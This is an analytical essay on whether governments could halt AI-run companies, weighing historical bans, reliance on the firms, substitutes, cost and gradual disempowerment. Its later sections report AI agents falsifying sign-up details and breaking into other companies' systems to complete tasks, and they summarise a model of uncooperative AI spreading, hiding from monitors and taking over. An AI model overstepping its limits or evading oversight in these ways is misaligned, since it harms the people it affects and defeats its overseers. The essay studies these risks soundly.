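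Some founders now run companies this way to earn a living. The Irish Times' *No employees and prototypes within days* (2026) describes a start-up with no employees that has a drug in animal testing. Its agents chose the disease and designed the trial. At another start-up, an agent is managing a budget of about $500,000 to build a laboratory. Both start-ups still have founders who can stop them.

Nobody counts AI-run companies, but American business applications give a hint. Under30CEO's *Solo Business Applications Climb as AI Fills the First Hire* reports research by the economist Liya Palagashvili on industries where AI can do much of the work. In two years, applications that showed no early sign of hiring rose 26.8 per cent, to about 281,000 a quarter, while applications from likely employers fell 6.4 per cent. She calls the work preliminary and has not shown that AI caused the change.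 However, the article also cites a study in which small companies that adopted AI added more staff than similar companies that did not. Teo (2026), in *AI-native companies are testing a leaner model of scale*, cites research on more than 2,900 start-ups in which those built around AI had fewer staff and fewer layers of management, but warns that nobody knows how durable they are.

Critch's version 1a begins when management software makes more money than human managers do. No published trial has shown this yet, but AI systems have improved quickly, so the existing trials are weak evidence about 2028.

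### How long past halts took

Each delay below runs from when experts, officials or an organised campaign first pointed out the harm to when the main activity stopped.

| Halt | Years from warning | Dependence | Visible harm | Substitute | Split among firms | Point of control | Who paid | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British slave trade | 20 (1787–1807) | Moderate | Known, but far away | Workers already held; foreign sugar | No | Ports and ships | Traders, consumers, taxpayers | Yes, but foreign ships took over until the 1860s |
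| British colonial slavery | 15 (1823–1838) | High for planters, lower for Britain | Yes, after the Jamaica rising | Paid labour | No | Parliament ruled the colonies | Taxpayers; the freed people got nothing | Yes |
| American slavery | 85 (1780–1865) | Very high in the South | Yes | None that owners accepted | No | None short of war | Owners, and both sides' dead | Yes |
| American alcohol | 94 (1826–1920) | State revenue, until the income tax | Yes | Illegal drink | No | Large breweries only | Brewers and their workers | No, 14 years |
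| American leaded petrol | 73 (1922–1995) | High for petrol, low for lead | Not without blood tests | Unleaded petrol | Carmakers, then large refiners | Refineries | Motorists, small refiners | Yes |
| CFCs in rich countries | 22 (1974–1996) | Moderate | The ozone hole | Several | DuPont and others | 38 producers | Producers and customers | Yes, with one large breach |
| German nuclear power | 37 (1986–2023) | Moderate | Accidents abroad | Coal, imports, wind and solar | Owners also sold coal power | 17 reactors, four main owners | The state and electricity customers | So far |
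| Italian closures of 2020 | Under two months | Very high, so many exemptions | Yes, within weeks | Remote work, for some | No | Registered workplaces | Mostly the state | Six weeks, as a temporary measure |
| Chinese bitcoin mining | 8 (2013–2021) | Low | Mainly to officials | Mining abroad | No | Electricity supply | Owners | Partly |
| Chinese school tutoring | 3 (2018–2021) | High among parents | The cost to families | After-school sessions | No | Licences and stock listings | Shareholders and staff | Partly |
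| OpenAI's most capable training | Days (September 2026) | Low | Yes, to the company | Existing models | Rivals carried on | One firm's computers | OpenAI | 11 days |

Some of the starting dates are debatable. American slavery is dated from Pennsylvania's 1780 law to free people gradually, alcohol from the founding of a national temperance society, and bitcoin and tutoring from the first official Chinese warning or campaign. Lead takes 30 years instead of 73 if counted from Patterson's measurements in 1965, and German nuclear power takes 12 if counted from Fukushima.

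Six of the eleven halts took 20 years or more. In *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, people have about three years to act. Only three of the halts were that quick (tutoring, the 2020 closures and OpenAI's pause), and none of the three was both complete and permanent.

Most of the delay usually came before the decision. China warned about bitcoin for eight years and then closed the big mines in about two months. A government that had already decided what would trigger a halt could therefore act much faster than most of these figures suggest.

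### How much people would rely on the companies

Governments have seldom taken away something that people needed every day. Congress banned alcohol after the income tax had replaced the liquor tax as a source of revenue, and Italy's 2020 shutdown decree exempted food, energy and medicine. The American South depended on slavery, and ending it there took a war of the kind officials fear in version 1c.

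Nobody depends on AI-run companies in that way today. Closing every business described above would inconvenience some founders and a few hundred customers. Surveys could miss growing dependence, however, because a firm that uses no AI may buy its parts, insurance or software from one that does.

Critch's argument is weak on how fast dependence grows. A reader commenting on *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* objected that almost every version of the argument assumes a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change. Big companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may push back against automated ones. This gives governments more time, but it does not change the outcome if automated firms eventually win.

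Clarke expects society to depend more deeply on AI than it did on earlier technologies. The agricultural and industrial revolutions made some skills obsolete, but production still required people at most stages. In the economy he describes, most people would no longer be needed.

### Harm that no single product causes

Officials act fastest when they can trace harm to one place, as New Jersey did when it closed the Bayway refinery in 1924. In the production web scenario, thousands of companies together use up farmland and drinking water, and each can say that its share is small. No product is defective, so there is nothing to recall and no obvious company to sue.

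Regulators restricted lead and CFCs even though nobody could trace a child's blood lead to a particular refinery, or a skin cancer to a particular spray can. Congress let the EPA act on a significant risk, and the Montreal Protocol limited a whole class of chemicals. A legislature could set a similar standard of proof for AI-run companies, so the lack of provable harm is one of the weakest reasons for inaction in Critch's story.

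Regulators would also lose the financial records they could otherwise follow if the companies stopped using ordinary money. Scientists found the illegal CFC-11 by measuring the air, without seeing any company's accounts. Governments could similarly monitor water tables, land ownership and electricity use. But these measurements would show physical damage, which appears late, and would not show the companies' goals.

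A law against AI-run companies would be harder to write than a ban on CFCs, because a CFC has a chemical formula and there is no equivalent test for such a company. Luna chose the stock and recommended the dismissal, while people signed the lease and employed the staff. If a law banned companies without human managers, many would appoint a director who approves whatever the software proposes, much as Chinese tutors posed as housekeepers. Lawmakers could instead require a named person to answer for certain decisions, such as borrowing or buying land, but inspectors would still have to find out whether that person understood what they were signing.

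The warnings may also not be clear enough. Clarke thinks that if change comes too fast, the first clear warning may be the disaster itself, and if it comes too slowly, people may ignore the signs. He leans towards thinking fast change is worse, because institutions move slowly even when they are alarmed. He suggests describing the early signs in advance so that people recognise them. The pandemic closures are some evidence that governments can act within weeks, but everyone could see on television that the virus was killing people in hospitals, whereas people in version 1d are getting free houses.

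Governments have banned alcohol and tutoring even though both were popular. Customers of AI-run companies would have the same reason to evade a ban as drinkers and parents did.

### Human-run firms as the substitute

Companies run by people are the obvious substitute for companies run by AI, and in 2026 there are plenty of them. Their managers know the suppliers and can hire staff. Refiners in the 1970s had to find new ways to raise octane, but replacing Andon Market would require hardly any invention.

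A halt could also be partial. A law might require people to make a company's main decisions but still allow AI tools for writing code or answering customers, just as bans on leaded petrol still allowed drivers to buy unleaded. The more AI services customers could keep using, the less they would gain by evading the rule.

This substitute disappears if people stop learning the work. Clarke points out that if AI systems did most of the work of doctors, lawyers and business managers, societies would probably save money by closing most of the schools that train people for those jobs. Reopening a medical school is slow, and its first graduates need experienced doctors to train them. Skills can decay until they can't be recovered, as Taiwan's oldest nuclear plant decayed until it could no longer be restarted.

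In his comments on Clarke's essay, Rohin Shah expected that while people could still prevent the failure, AI systems would be replacing individual workers inside institutions. He thought that by the time they replaced whole institutions, it would probably be far too late to prevent it.

### What a halt would cost, early and late

A simple formula shows how much the timing matters. Let *s* be the AI-run share of a country's output, *r* the part of that share which other firms can replace, and *t* the length of the halt in years. The loss, as a share of one year's output, is:

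s × (1 − r) × t

Suppose a government acts early, when AI-run companies produce 2 per cent of output and other producers can replace nine-tenths of that share, and the disruption lasts a year. The loss is 0.02 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.002, or 0.2 per cent of a year's output. Now suppose the government waits until AI-run companies produce 40 per cent of output, other producers can replace only three-tenths of that share, and the disruption lasts two years. The loss is 0.4 × 0.7 × 2 = 0.56, or 56 per cent of a year's output.

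These inputs are invented, and real ones could be very different. The late figure is probably too low for such a case, because a human-run factory that cannot get one essential part from an AI-run supplier has to stop too. On the other hand, the formula keeps *r* fixed, although people would rebuild some of the missing capacity during the two years.

Kaufmann and Pape estimate that Britain's campaign against the slave trade cost slightly more than a year's national income in total, so at least one country has paid as much as the late halt would cost. But Britain spread the cost over sixty years, at less than 2 per cent a year. The late halt would cut output by 28 per cent for two years running, a much deeper fall than Italy's in the spring of 2020.

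The loss depends heavily on how much of the companies' output others could replace. If the companies still produced 40 per cent of output for the two years but others could replace nine-tenths of it, the loss would fall from 56 to 8 per cent. Keeping human-run firms and their skills in existence would therefore help insure against the loss, at the cost of higher prices in the meantime.

### Firms that might want a halt

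Carmakers turned against lead, and DuPont against CFCs, largely for commercial reasons. Human-run companies would have at least as good a reason to want limits on AI-run competitors, and so would their employees and professions such as law and medicine that already control who may practise. Research by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig, mentioned by Under30CEO, suggests that AI will make the largest firms even larger. If they are right, midsize companies would have good reason to support a halt, as large refiners did when small ones had exemptions from the lead limits.

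The AI developers' position is less clear. A rule that every important decision needs human approval would create a market for software that explains and records those decisions, and established developers could probably supply it more easily than new ones. OpenAI has already asked for mandatory national rules. But developers would give up much more by accepting a ban on companies run by AI, which may become their best customers, and unlike DuPont they have no other business to fall back on.

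In Critch's story, potential supporters of a halt disappear because companies that hold back from automation fall behind. A coalition for a halt would therefore be strongest at the beginning, when the harm is hardest to see. With lead and CFCs, by contrast, support grew because firms changed sides as the evidence improved. AI-run companies and their owners would also have more money each year to spend on lobbying, which would speed up the loss of support.

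### Data centres, chips and bank accounts

AI-run companies need data centres, which need a great deal of electricity, and officials in Sichuan and Texas have already used electricity as a point of control. Chips are another point of control, because one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes most of the advanced ones. Restricting chips would slow the industry's growth but would not stop companies that already had them.

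Cutting the power is a crude way to close a particular company, because the same data center may run an AI-managed retailer, a hospital's records and a bank. Cloud providers could switch off individual customers if they knew which ones were run by AI. Smaller models that run on ordinary computers would escape this control, much as home brewers escaped enforcement under Prohibition.

Ordinary business accounts may be the best way to control the companies in the early years. Every business in Andon's test needed a bank account, a debit card, a payment service and a web host, and all 12 sales came through Google's advertisements. One founder described by Under30CEO gets about 80 per cent of his revenue through Amazon. A government could require a handful of banks and platforms to refuse to serve companies that have no responsible person. Companies in the production web escape this control by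 using digital currencies or automated banks, but regulators would be able to see either step as it happened and could try to stop it.

Competition between states would weaken all these controls, because a company made of software can move abroad more easily than a planter or a bitcoin miner could. A trade rule like the Montreal Protocol's could cut AI-run companies off from customers in member countries, but it would be harder to enforce. Customs officers can test a refrigerator for CFCs, but they cannot tell from a shipment of screws whether an AI managed the factory.

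### Who would be paid, and whether a halt would last

Governments have usually compensated owners according to their political power, which British slaveholders had and Chinese tutoring firms lacked. The German court's rule may be the most useful model. It required the state to pay for what earlier laws had promised the utilities, but not for extra operating years they had been granted only months before losing them. A government that licensed AI-run companies for short periods, and said from the start that it might not renew the licenses, would owe their owners much less if it later halted them.

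Users could lose more than owners, because the free homes and retirement packages in Critch's stories would presumably end with the companies. An early halt would cost 0.2 per cent of output, or roughly $60 billion in the United States, which Congress could easily cover. The late halt would cost 56 per cent, and payments could not solve that problem, because they only move losses between groups and cannot supply goods that nobody is making any more. The relief programmes of 2020 worked partly because farms, power stations and supermarkets stayed open.

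Whether a halt lasts seems to depend on what happens to demand. People did not miss lead, but they kept wanting alcohol and tutoring, and they would keep wanting cheap goods after a halt to AI-run companies. Anyone who had kept a copy of the software could also start again illegally wherever there was enough computing power, without having to rebuild a plant. A permanent ban on AI-run companies would probably need continuous enforcement, which the lead ban has hardly needed.

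### Companies that resist being closed

Every industry in the table relied on people who could be frightened, fined, bought out or outvoted. Some resisted anyway, as when Octel bribed officials and Southern slaveholders went to war. In the last stage of Critch's story, the companies themselves defend their facilities, and there is no good precedent for that.

Today's systems are a long way from this. Lukas Petersson, one of Andon's founders, said the dismissal at the shop showed a persistent weakness in AI agents, which often fail to act unless prompted. A manager that needs prompting and forgets its own attendance policy is unlikely to organise its own defence. Faisal reports, though, that in the 77-hour test Google's model twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms, while Anthropic's refused to. OpenAI's agents went much further in July 2026, when they broke into other companies'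 systems. In both incidents, agents broke rules that were keeping them from completing a task, though they were not trying to avoid being shut down.

EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, has tried to model how such behaviour might spread. Its model divides AI labour into a cooperative pool and an uncooperative one. Ordinary development accidentally adds to the uncooperative pool, and monitoring finds some of the misbehaviour so that developers can fix it. Uncooperative systems also produce more of their own kind and get better at hiding. EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?* puts the uncooperative share at about 25 per cent in its central scenario, but small changes to the inputs lead to a complete takeover. The model is therefore more useful for identifying what to measure than for forecasting. The group also notes that uncooperative models cannot yet survive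 without human help, and expects this to change.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, distinguish a loss of control that people can contain, perhaps with heavy losses, from one that is permanent and ends in extinction. People might still be able to halt AI-run companies late, which would be a case of the first kind. They recommend giving each system only the permissions its task requires and preparing emergency plans in advance. For a shop like Andon Market, that would mean a spending limit on the debit card and a person who can cancel the card. Competition makes this difficult, because a company whose software needs approval to act is slower than one whose software does not.

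### Gradual disempowerment

People could lose control even if no AI system resisted, deceived anyone or seized power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and governments have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people's participation. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI systems take over these roles, each institution has less reason to respond to what people want. Losing influence over one institution also weakens people's influence over others, for example when companies in automated industries use their wealth to shape laws.

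Many past halts depended on people being needed, which seriously challenges any argument that they show societies could halt companies run by AI. Shoppers in 1975 could hurt the makers of CFC sprays by buying something else. The 60,000 people who rose in Jamaica were the plantations' workforce, and Parliament feared more risings. British voters could punish members who sided with the West India interest. If companies sold mostly to one another and states drew their revenue mostly from those companies, boycotts and strikes would lose much of their force, although people could still vote.

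Some critics reply that the argument gives too little weight to what useful AI systems could do for ordinary people. If the systems do what their users ask, users can ask them to watch for a loss of influence and to help organise against it. Critics also reply that people can keep power without working. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments in many countries are afraid to cut their pensions. Others accept that the process could happen but think a sudden takeover, by AI systems or by a small group of people using them, is more urgent. Stix and colleagues leave human disempowerment out of their classification because it is so uncertain.

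The first reply is partly right, but an honest adviser may tell each business owner to automate, because a single owner who refuses loses customers and changes nothing. Good advice to each owner does not produce an agreement among them. The comparison with pensioners is stronger, though pensioners live in societies where their children still work, vote and pay taxes. Nobody has seen whether their influence would survive in a country where hardly anyone's work was needed.

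### Two readings of the same record

On the hopeful reading, people stop industries once the harm is plain. The planters, the lead manufacturers and the CFC producers all had money, allies in government and experts who said there was no alternative, and all of them lost. Regulators acted against lead and CFCs before they were certain of the harm. AI-run companies would be less likely to survive than those industries were, because thousands of researchers and officials are already watching for the danger. The American government took a popular model off the market within hours over a flaw that had not yet hurt anyone, and OpenAI has paused its own training more than once. Human-run substitutes are widely available, and the companies need electricity, banks and customers that governments can reach. For the production web to succeed, all of these checks would have to fail in every major economy,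 and keep failing for years while people complained.

On the other reading, it would be too late to stop this industry by the time its harm was plain. Most of the halts took decades, and societies could safely wait because the lead and sugar industries were never going to take over the factories, the police or the monitoring. Waiting usually made those halts easier, as substitutes improved and firms came to support them. Waiting would make AI-run companies harder to halt, since each year they would produce a larger share of output and others could replace less of it. Early on, when a halt would cause almost no disruption, the companies would seem clearly beneficial. Stirling (2018), in *How Deep Is Incumbency?*, warns that policymakers tend to think they can act on an entrenched industry from outside, when its influence runs through the institutions they are using. If a government's own advisers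 and auditors were AI systems, the industry's influence would literally run through that government.

Stirling also thinks that radical change can come rather easily when the time is right, so even this warning allows for the hopeful reading. The two views differ mainly on whether people will see serious harm while human-run firms can still take over the work. The events of 2026 give some support to each. AI agents caused real damage while AI-run shops were still failing to make a profit, which is early enough for a halt, but Washington's main response was a voluntary accord.
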